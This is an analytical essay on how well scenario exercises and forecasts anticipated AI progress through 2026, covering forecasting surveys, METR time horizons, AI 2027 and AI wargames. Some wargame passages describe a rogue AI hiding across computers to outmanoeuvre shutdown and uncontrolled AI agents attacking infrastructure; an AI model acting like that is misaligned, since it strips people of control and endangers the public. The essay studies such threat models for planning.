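At the second workshop, held at a port, average confidence was 81.1% before the exercise and 81.4% after all the scenarios. Yet 198 of the 285 judgements had changed, either in the recommendation or in the confidence in it. At the first workshop, 189 of 343 changed, and overall confidence again did not change significantly.

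Although the average at the port was stable, judgements shifted toward the middle of the confidence range. The number made with at least 90% confidence fell from 114 to 103, as advocates of scenarios would hope, but the number made with less than 70% confidence also fell, from 80 to 71. The number in between grew from 91 to 111.

Experts tended to change their judgements to suit the scenario they had worked through. After the morning session at the port, they had changed 62 judgements about investments that their group considered useful in its scenario, and 63% of those changes were favourable to the investment. They had also changed 70 judgements about investments that their group considered wasteful, and 69% of those changes were unfavourable. Across all changed judgements, 47% were favourable.

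Experts who began with complete certainty were the least likely to change their judgements. They changed 37% of them after one scenario, compared with 71% for the port group as a whole. Phadnis and colleagues point out that this is partly a result of how change was measured, because someone who is already certain can't become more certain.

The third workshop gave a different sign of open-mindedness, when experts chose between four ways of investing, from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for a general purpose. The share who chose specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50%. People who come to prefer flexibility are acting as if the future had become less certain, even if their stated confidence has not changed. But half still chose specific projects, and without a control group, the shift could have come from a day of discussion with other experts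 rather than from the scenarios.

None of the three workshops measured the range of outcomes participants expected. Confidence in a recommendation is a poor substitute, because someone can go from 80% sure that a port should expand to 80% sure that it should not, reversing their view with no change in confidence.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things.

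| Study | Participants | Control group | What it measured | Effect of scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schoemaker | Business students | No | Width of 90% intervals | Wider |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Psychology students | Yes | Confidence in a forecast | Higher |
| Goodwin and colleagues | Business students | Yes | Spread implied by confidence | No clear change |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport experts | No | Confidence in a recommendation | No clear change |

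Only the first of these results is about the width of a stated interval, and it is also the only one that favours scenarios. The table can't show whether scenarios widen ranges without reducing confidence or Schoemaker's students would have given wider ranges anyway.

The number of scenarios seems to matter less than planners hope. In Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment, a second scenario did not reduce participants' confidence, and pairs of opposing scenarios did not make Goodwin's students expect more variation. Advocates recommend several scenarios so that each reminds people of the others, but readers can pick the one they already believe.

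Detail makes a particular story more convincing, as the Istanbul forecasters showed, but it may have little effect on how wide a range people give. In the experiment on house prices and Covid deaths, Derbyshire and colleagues gave some participants a simple diagram of causes and others a complicated one. They expected the complicated diagrams to produce wider ranges, because more causes leave more room for surprises. Participants recognised the extra complexity, but the two groups' ranges did not differ significantly. Fischhoff and colleagues likewise found that adding detail to a fault tree had small effects compared with leaving branches out.

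Who writes the scenarios may matter more. Goodwin and colleagues cite research in which people who wrote their own scenarios found them more plausible and became less overconfident. That would favour workshops where participants write the scenarios over ones where they receive a finished set, though participants can only include what they think of.

Morgan and Keith were therefore right that detailed stories distort people's sense of probability and that people neglect what a list omits. But the experiments don't support their further claim that working with scenarios generally narrows expectations. The evidence better fits a simpler account, in which people shift their expectations towards the futures they have worked through, unless they are already certain or have recent evidence that seems to point the other way. Their range of expectations should widen if those futures lie outside it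 and narrow if they lie within it.

### The experiment that AI exercises need

None of these studies involved AI, and participants in an AI exercise may hold stronger views about AI than business students do about phone sales. A direct test would randomly assign people who had signed up for an AI exercise to one of three sessions of equal length. The first group would work through a wide set of scenarios, and the second through a set clustered around steady progress. The third would discuss data on past AI progress, with no scenarios, to show how much of any change in expectations comes from spending a day on the subject.

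Everyone would give 80% intervals before the session, immediately afterwards and three months later. Each end of the interval would have its own question, because asking for a range produces narrower intervals. The quantities, such as a test score, a company's revenue, the number of AI laws passed and the price of computing power, should be able to move independently, and all should be known within a year.

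If Morgan and Keith are right, both scenario groups should narrow their intervals on the day of the exercise, relative to the third group. If the effect depends on the content of the stories, the first group should widen its intervals that day and the second should narrow them. The three-month follow-up would show whether any change lasts after participants return to ordinary work, a question that Phadnis and colleagues also raise.

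Learning whether wider intervals were better would take the full year. Under the interval score, raising the top of an 80% interval improves the expected score only if the outcome has more than a 10% chance of lying above the new top. If the original intervals were already wide enough, a workshop that frightened everyone into widening them at both ends would make their expected scores worse.

The organisers would also need to ask about many quantities, preferably in several workshops in different years, because a hundred participants who forecast the same ten quantities still provide only ten outcomes to score.

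## AI forecasts and AI scenarios checked against 2025 and 2026

AI forecasts are easier to score than most scenario sets because they often include a test, a date and sometimes a range. They cover only a few years, but AI changed so fast in those years that results had a good chance of falling outside a range that was too narrow. When a result did fall outside, it is harder to tell whether the range was too narrow or in the wrong place.

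### A year of forecasts with ranges

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 people replied. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so this group seemed more likely than most to overestimate AI progress. Respondents could add 80% intervals to their forecasts, and Epoch AI published how often those intervals contained the outcome.

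| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
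| Revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Taken together, about 702 of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, or 77%. That is close to the stated 80% and far better than the finance chiefs' 36% for stock returns. (The OSWorld figure may be slightly off, because Epoch AI raised the outcome from 66.3% after publishing.)

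A high hit rate on one question is little evidence that the intervals were wide, because everyone was forecasting the same number. The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, so even an interval of a few points around it would have contained the result. The questions on which the median was badly wrong are more informative. On Cybench it was 20 points too low, but 70% of the intervals reached the actual score. Revenue was nearly double the median forecast, and 58% of the intervals still contained it. Many respondents had evidently allowed for a large error in their best guess.

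However, this result overstates how well forecasters in general set intervals. Fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave a usable interval, and those who did had probably thought the most about uncertainty. Five of the seven questions were about test scores, and four of those scores were percentages, so a modest interval covered much of the scale. Revenue, which has no upper limit, had the lowest hit rate.

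Much of the error in the revenue forecast came from the survey form, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion. That figure relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the printed figure, and the same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion. If respondents reasoned in multiples, as many of their written explanations suggest, the old number accounts for nearly half of the error on a ratio scale. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose 4.8-fold in a single year.

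The FrontierMath median was accurate partly by luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The Epoch AI analyst who reviewed the survey had predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by December, and blames that error partly on reading too much into o3.

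Five of the seven median forecasts were too low and two were too high. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 45% of the time, so the survey gives little sign of a general bias. The two large misses outside the test scores went in opposite directions, with revenue at nearly twice its median forecast and public concern at less than a third of its median forecast.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers would go from "medium" to "high", and it did. The median chance for persuasion was 40%, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the question had no correct answer.

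### What superforecasters and researchers expected

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did worse. Of the 169 participants, some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records at predicting world events. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. Four of those concerned AI tests, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

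| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four errors in the AI forecasts were on the slow side, but the superforecasters expected too much progress in clean energy. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was about 10,000. The specialists were further off on both. Assuming that technology moves faster than it seems would have improved the AI forecasts but made the clean energy forecasts less accurate.

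Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two crude rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. On AI, though, continuing the trend was not straightforward, because forecasters had more than one trend to choose from.

Todd (2026) describes this difficulty in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above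 the average, but AI reached 53% a year early.

The AI Digest readers forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. About eight months later, the LEAP panel forecast a lower score for the end of 2026. The readers came close with older information, so the result can't have been impossible to foresee. The panel seems to have placed its forecast too low, probably in large part because of who was chosen for it.

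Todd gives two reasons for forecasting slower progress than occurred. First, Todd mistakenly expected later gains in test scores to be about as small as early ones. On the curve that scores had been following, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Second, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast a value halfway between the earlier trend and the faster one.

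A forecast set halfway between two trends can look too high or too low when the real error is that its range is too narrow. Suppose an ability doubles every seven months on the old trend and every four months on the new one. After two years it will have grown about 11-fold or 64-fold. The midpoint on a ratio scale is about 26-fold, and a range of a factor of two either side runs from 13 to 52, which contains neither outcome. The forecast will seem too low if the new trend continues and too high if the old one returns. In both cases, the range covered only the variation around a compromise that the forecaster had no particular reason to believe.

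Mathematics was the largest surprise. Todd reports a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that AI did so in September 2026, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%, so an 80% interval based on that forecast would have started after 2027 and missed the actual date.

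Still, Todd's own record is less one-sided than that headline suggests. Three of five formal forecasts landed inside their 80% intervals, and the other two were too slow. Intervals that wide should capture four of five outcomes on average, but a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer about a quarter of the time. A later forecast was probably too fast. Todd expected the leading AI companies to reach a combined run rate of $225 billion by the end of 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $131 billion in late autumn.

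### A forecast whose yardstick changed

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of task an AI can complete. It pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve for each AI model that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A horizon of five hours means the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person five hours, though the model usually works much faster.

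In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 by year-end. Cotra allowed for a possible speed-up and gave a median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. Cotra wrote at Planned Obsolescence that the forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

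In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours. By that estimate, Cotra's January forecast was very accurate, and the revision was off by a factor of almost four.

But METR had changed the test. Its old set of tasks could not give reliable readings above 16 hours, because it contained few tasks that long. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 on that set ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the 27-hour figure comes from the new tasks whose answers can be checked. Nobody knows what the same models would have scored on a longer version of the old test.

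METR finds that horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a five-hour horizon in late 2025 would grow to roughly 50 hours a year later, above Cotra's 80th percentile. So the January range contained the outcome if we use the reported number, but was too low if we use the old scale.

The human times behind the scale are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for METR often timing only a few people per task and for some people failing. The doubling time barely changed, but the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were consistently fast or slow for their profession. If the same factor applies to the new tasks, 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62 hours, which extends beyond Cotra's range at both ends.

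Equal multiples on the time-horizon scale are not equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) looked at 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means the early trend that forecasters extended did not reflect steady growth in ability.

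Cotra made ten other forecasts that did not depend on METR's test. In each of five fields, she chose an easier task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance. If her forecasts are well calibrated, AI should do about four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the deadline.

By mid-August, Cotra counted two of the easier tasks as done, since AI had beaten a Pokémon game at roughly a child's pace and solved the hardest problem at the year's Mathematical Olympiad. AI could probably also make a simple story game, but it could not yet organise a child's birthday party or make a coherent four-minute film. Of the harder tasks, AI had achieved only publishable mathematics, and only "in spirit", since it might not yet write the paper well. It was still far from being able to plan a wedding. Cotra, again writing at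 Planned Obsolescence, judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than forecast. Yet the number of completed tasks is on course to be about what calibrated ranges should produce, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule.

### Published scenarios, variable by variable

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small research group, the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI might take over its own development during 2027. Its many dated figures make it unusually easy to check. In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios that run to about 2029. The slowest is "Plateau", in which AI hits technical limits. The UK Government Office for Science's scenarios describe 2030.

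| Scenario and variable | In the scenario | Record so far | Scenario was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*: leading company's run rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| *AI 2027*: leading company's run rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Too slow |
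| *AI 2027*: lead over rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months | Too large |
| *AI 2027*: AI speeds up AI progress 1.7 times | About April 2027 | About November 2026 | Too slow |
| "Plateau": abilities, late 2026 | Levelling off | Task lengths doubling every 3.6 months | Too slow |
| "Plateau": investment | Drying up | Anthropic worth $1.28 trillion at its flotation | Too slow |
| "Plateau": coding agents, mid-2026 | Routine in software teams | In wide use | About right |
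| UK scenarios: share of mental work AI does better than people | A minority in "Slow Burn", nearly all in "Take-Off" | Due in 2030 | Not yet known |

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the measurable variables had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The graders averaged by category. Weighting the 15 individual predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Both are higher because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. By August the project's estimate had risen to 70–90%.

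Forecasters who grade their own work can also make choices that favor them. The chart of coding time horizons that accompanied *AI 2027* contained an error, and actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the chart showed. Compared with a corrected curve from the same model, progress was 1.04 times as fast. The project reports both figures, but a strict auditor would use 0.66 because readers in 2025 saw only the chart with the error.

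Todd notes that the *AI 2027* authors meant it as the single most likely course of events and expected the median to fall later, so slower progress does not by itself prove them wrong. The most likely date and the median can be far apart when delays have no limit. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Eli Lifland gives a 10th percentile of June 2027, a median of January 2030 and a 90th percentile of October 2070 for an "automated coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. His median is about 15 times as far from the 90th percentile as from the 10th. A scenario set at the most likely date will usually turn out too early, and people who plan around it alone will learn nothing about how long the delays could be.

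The same update gives Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% range as January 2027 to April 2030, and Brendan Halstead's as January 2027 to January 2050. These ranges are not narrow, yet events surprised all three forecasters within three months. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that about 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this amounts to a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

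So a forecaster can be overconfident about the present even while being vague about a distant date. But the surprise rests on an uncertain estimate. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace plausible, and at the bottom of that range AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times.

These authors' forecast dates have also moved in both directions, later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. A ministry that used the best evidence available in February 2026 to slow *AI 2027* to 65% of its pace would have adjusted the speed of AI research in the wrong direction.

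Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that *AI 2027* is still much too fast where it matters most. He compares the scenario with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times those the companies observed. Part of the gap exists because the scenario's figures refer to tidy test tasks, while the companies measured untidy real ones, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. But a labour ministry would care about the untidy work. An exercise that bases its pace on test scores and its consequences on everyday experience of jobs could be wrong by a factor of a hundred when it combines the two.

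The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios have done better as a set than "Plateau" has as a single story. They range from a new AI winter to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems doing AI research drive very fast growth. Progress up to late 2026 falls well within that range. The centre chose scenarios that were thought-provoking as well as plausible, which may have helped it include the extremes.

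In "Plateau", progress stalls because AI learns quickly where software can check its answers but poorly elsewhere. Progress did not stall, but something like this uneven learning did occur. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports, while scores on checkable tasks kept climbing. The centre had included this weakness in its slow scenario, but it appeared while progress was fast. The emissions scenarios had the same trouble with a world that was green in one region and coal-burning in another.

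The set has two main axes, the speed of progress and whether one actor dominates. Neither separates AI's capabilities from its economic effects, and the centre argues that futures without disruption are unlikely. Todd found no large effect on output or employment by October 2026, despite AI's rapid gains. If that were still true in 2029, the set might cover the actual speed of progress but not the actual social effects.

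The British scenarios cannot be scored until 2030. Events in 2025 should not count when scoring the 2026 edition, because it was published after they happened. Progress has not slowed in the way the "Slow Burn" scenario describes, but it still could in the four years that remain.

### How one mistake produces many misses

Errors in AI forecasts tend to be correlated because many of the forecasts depend on the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI found that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld were correlated with scores on the other three tests in the AI Digest survey, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying ability.

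How badly the superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament depends on whether the four AI outcomes were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, which would be overwhelming evidence against the forecasts. If a single variable, the pace of progress, decided all four, that chance equals the chance of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That is still a poor result, but a careful forecaster will occasionally have one.

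Most cases lie between those extremes. If the errors in n forecasts have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of r, their average is only as informative about bias as the average of this many independent errors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If their correlation is 0.7, the five test scores in the AI Digest survey are worth about 1.3 independent forecasts. At a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only about two. Adding more benchmarks to a scorecard therefore soon adds little information. Forecasts for a different year, or of a quantity that does not depend much on AI ability, add more.

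The forecasters also share mistakes. Everyone who used the AI Digest form saw the same out-of-date revenue figure, and everyone who answered before the o3 announcement lacked that news. Many people in early 2025 had to decide whether the recent speed-up would last. It did, and those who had chosen a forecast in between all forecast too low. Interviewing more forecasters would have made a ministry more confident without giving it much more evidence.

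A panel that thinks the pace of AI progress is uncertain should widen all its intervals, and expect the outcomes to fall inside or outside them together. A designer who treats the variables as separate may write one scenario with fast growth in test scores, slow growth in revenue and average growth in computing power, and another with the reverse. Both scenarios would stay close to the centre on overall progress, and neither would describe a year in which everything grows fast.

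### Slow misses, fast misses and how to tell width from placement

Whether missed forecasts mostly underestimated or overestimated AI progress depends on who chose the forecasts. Most of the misses in Todd's review underestimated it. In the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), four of the five settled predictions overestimated it, including the predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that radiology would end as a career. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, was correct, though superforecasters had given that event a 2.3% chance.

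The ledger collects the loudest public claims, and people get attention for saying that something dramatic is about to happen, so its sample tilts towards forecasts that were too fast. Todd's sample tilts towards forecasts that were too slow because of its date. A forecast for December 2026 that is too slow can fail in April, as soon as the score passes it, while one that is too fast cannot fail until the year is over. Any review before the deadline will therefore find too many forecasts that were too slow when the things being forecast mostly go up.

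Early signs suggest that some predictions will prove too fast. In October, OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections, according to a report cited in the AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). *AI 2027* valued the leading company at $2.5 trillion in 2026, about twice Anthropic's value when it went public.

The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record can't show whether the forecasts understated the range of outcomes, because the predictions have no probabilities attached. A 48% hit rate would be poor for forecasters who were sure of each prediction, but well calibrated for forecasters who gave each one an even chance.

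One way to tell whether a scenario's range was misplaced or too narrow is to change its speed and see whether the other errors disappear. *AI 2027* fails this test because its variables were off by different factors. By mid-2025, the best SWE-bench score had risen by 2.5 points instead of 13, about a fifth of the expected gain. The rise to a $500 billion valuation took six months instead of two, a third of the expected pace. Revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario. Slowing the whole scenario to 65% of its original speed would have left the SWE-bench score and valuation rising too fast and made revenue growth clearly too slow. An exercise based on *AI 2027* would have needed a wider spread between variables as well as a different pace.

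Ratios between variables offer a second test, because a general speed-up that raises both variables by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's value in 2026 is about 45 times its annual revenue. When Anthropic went public in November, the ratio was about 16. Investors pay more for faster growth, so faster progress should have raised the ratio. Anthropic's revenue was far above the scenario's figure and its value was far below, so no single shift towards faster or slower AI would have corrected both.

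When superforecasters judge what AI can do, the larger problem seems to be where their ranges sit, rather than how wide they are. They underestimated the pace of progress in the 2022 tournament and, as Todd reports, again on the LEAP panel, which started three years later. There is weaker evidence of a lasting bias among people who follow AI closely. Their forecasts for 2025 were close on most test scores, too low on revenue and too high on public concern, and they were later surprised by AI's progress in mathematics. The direction of their errors depends largely on the subject, so moving their ranges up would fix some errors and worsen others. Their ranges mainly need to allow for the links between AI's abilities, money and public reaction being stronger or weaker than expected.

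The pending forecasts could sharpen this if they come due in different circumstances. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios run to about 2029 and the British ones to 2030. If progress continued at its present rate, all three would be scored against much the same event. A slowdown in one of those years would be more informative, because it would show whether forecasters who had learned to expect rapid progress had also kept their ranges wide enough to include a slowdown.

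## Which outcomes AI wargames produce and which they leave out

A written scenario such as *AI 2027* fixes its numbers in advance, so anyone can compare them with events. A wargame has no such numbers, and its range consists of every ending players could reach under its rules, most of which never come up in play. To judge that range, we have to follow a game from start to finish and identify which outcomes each stage excludes.

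### From the opening to the ending

The organisers of a game choose the players, write the opening, decide which moves are allowed, appoint someone to rule on the results and decide when to stop. Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to advanced AI, shows the effect of these choices well because its designers have run both loosely and tightly structured versions.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 early role-play events with 3 to 70 participants. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything they thought of. A game lasted four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. Each turn, players negotiated and submitted public and private actions, and the facilitator then announced how the world had changed. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income keeping the public mostly content,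 and China preparing to build a small city on Mars.

Free play led to stories about everything from religion to the supply of computer chips, but the variety made patterns hard to find, so the designers fixed the cast and the available technologies. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Cambridge centre where the game began, this made the game more consistent and allowed facilitators with less expertise to run it. Fixing these elements makes games easier to compare but also removes some of the differences between them.

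The cast of the 2020 version is an example. Its eight roles were the president and defence chief of the United States, their counterparts in China, and the chief executive and head of AI at Alphabet and at Tencent. No role represented OpenAI, and Anthropic did not yet exist. Players could found new organisations, and a few did, so the rules allowed a future in which young companies lead the field, but no player was assigned to pursue it.

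To move along the technology tree, teams assign units of AI "talent" to a project and roll one die for each unit. The rolls affect when an advance arrives, but the tree fixes which advances are possible and in what order. The designers also choose the odds. Suppose transformative AI requires four advances in sequence, and a team has a 50% chance of making the next one each turn. The team will succeed within eight turns in 64% of games, or in 94% if the designers raise the chance per turn to 70%. A count of how the games ended would therefore mostly reflect the odds the designers chose.

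The facilitator judges what happens when a team makes a move outside the tree. Suppose a team secretly breaks a treaty, and the facilitator thinks inspectors have a 60% chance of noticing. If the facilitator rolls dice, the team will get away with it in about four games out of ten, but if the facilitator always picks the likelier result, the team will never get away with it.

Sometimes the players' beliefs determine how a game ends. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game played by prominent AI thinkers and former officials. The players spent a few months of game time unplugging servers around the world to shut down a rogue AI, but by then it was hiding on a handful of other computers. They largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, and counted the game as lost. Players who thought such an AI less capable might have made the same moves and counted the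 game as won.

Players can also narrow the range of outcomes by behaving too sensibly. Avin and colleagues told their players to be realistic but not overly conservative, and suggested that one action in ten be something the players thought had only a 10% chance of happening. This advice is sound because a future with no unusual actions is unlikely. A five-turn game in which four teams each take two actions per turn has 40 actions. If each action has an independent 10% chance of being unusual in real life, the chance that none is unusual is only 1.5%.

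Confusion can instead make outcomes more varied. As the technologies multiplied, some players chose among them at random or took the first that seemed good enough. Avin and colleagues think real decision-makers might do the same if AI progress became fast and unpredictable. But if the players were only struggling with an unfamiliar game, the extra variety isn't evidence about the future of AI.

A game's stopping rule can exclude a whole class of futures. CSER notes that early games typically continued until radically transformative AI emerged, meaning AI that changes society profoundly. If every game ends this way, the results can't show how often such AI fails to appear. A ministry deciding whether to prepare for a long plateau in AI progress would find no plateaus in the record, even if the rules gave them a fair chance of occurring.

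### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between 2020 and 2024 and found that the same storylines recurred. Teams raced each other, international agreements emerged and then came under strain, weak cybersecurity let rivals catch up, and unexpected crises changed the course of a game. Good endings almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. The early games had gone much the same way, with players in nearly all of them pursuing more advanced AI even after previous advances had proved destabilising.

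No team in the 43 games delayed deploying an AI system because of safety concerns. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that the games rarely produce such delays. If each game independently had a 7% chance of including one, the chance of seeing none would be only about 4%.

Yet OpenAI had done this in 2019, before the first of those games, when it held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for nearly nine months, citing the risk of misuse. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since GPT-2 had little commercial value and no rival was about to win a race with it. Still, a safety delay was a known possibility in 2020, and none of the 43 groups of players produced one.

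The players may have been right that the pressure of a race would overwhelm caution, but they may also have been responding to the game's incentives. A team that waits in Intelligence Rising gives up research progress to guard against an accident that the facilitator may never announce. Players also chose to join a game about advanced AI, and many will want to see it developed. A real chief executive deciding whether to delay a product has to consider investors, but also regulators, lawyers and worried staff, few of whom are represented in the game.

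Besides sharing rules, the 43 games drew on the same three facilitators, who had helped design the game, and on socially similar groups of players. The facilitators' ideas about AI therefore shaped the games through both the technology tree and the rulings, and few players had backgrounds that would lead them to dispute either. Players could object to rulings in debriefs, which helps correct a facilitator's blind spots, but not those the players share.

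The designers made AI progress faster in the game than in their own median forecasts, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the faster pace proved more accurate. In 2020 the designers had listed the faster timeline as a limitation. They chose it partly because role play suits large changes, partly to make the game more dramatic, and partly because decision-makers would most need the practice if AI did advance that fast.

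So a game can come closer to what happens than its designers' beliefs do, if they deliberately depart from those beliefs. This counts against the idea that exercises simply inherit forecasters' errors. But the faster pace only moved the range of outcomes closer to what happened. It didn't widen the range, because all the games shared that pace. If AI progress had stalled in 2022, the same decision would have made every game too fast.

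### One crisis, many groups

RAND's "Day After" exercises give players far less influence over events. The format is decades old. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* explains that researchers had used it to study nuclear proliferation before adapting it to an imagined conflict with Iran. They ran the Iran exercise six times, revising it as they went. In the AI exercises, 10 to 16 people typically spend two hours playing members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor.

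*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to advise the president. Whatever they advise, they learn in the second turn, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

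The runs could therefore differ only in what people said. All four groups argued about whether China or a rogue AI was behind the attack, because the answer determined whether to confront China or work with it. All four wanted a way to shut down vulnerable machines selectively and to strike back at the AI. Only two discussed how the public would react, and only one pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications everyone's plans depended on.

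Repeating an exercise helps catch problems that only some groups raise. If a quarter of groups would raise a problem, four runs have a 32% chance of missing it and ten runs have a 6% chance. RAND has since run another scenario ten times. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 119 participants responded to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Those ten runs should give a fuller list of what a government would need in that crisis, but they all start from the same virus.

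Who takes part also matters. Of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations. One group consisted entirely of current or former government officials, while another had only one such official. The participants were more varied than those in Intelligence Rising, and RAND deliberately invited people from many agencies. However, they all had to assume that technology and world politics had barely changed in the 12 to 18 months before the crisis, so no group could face it during a recession or under a very different government.

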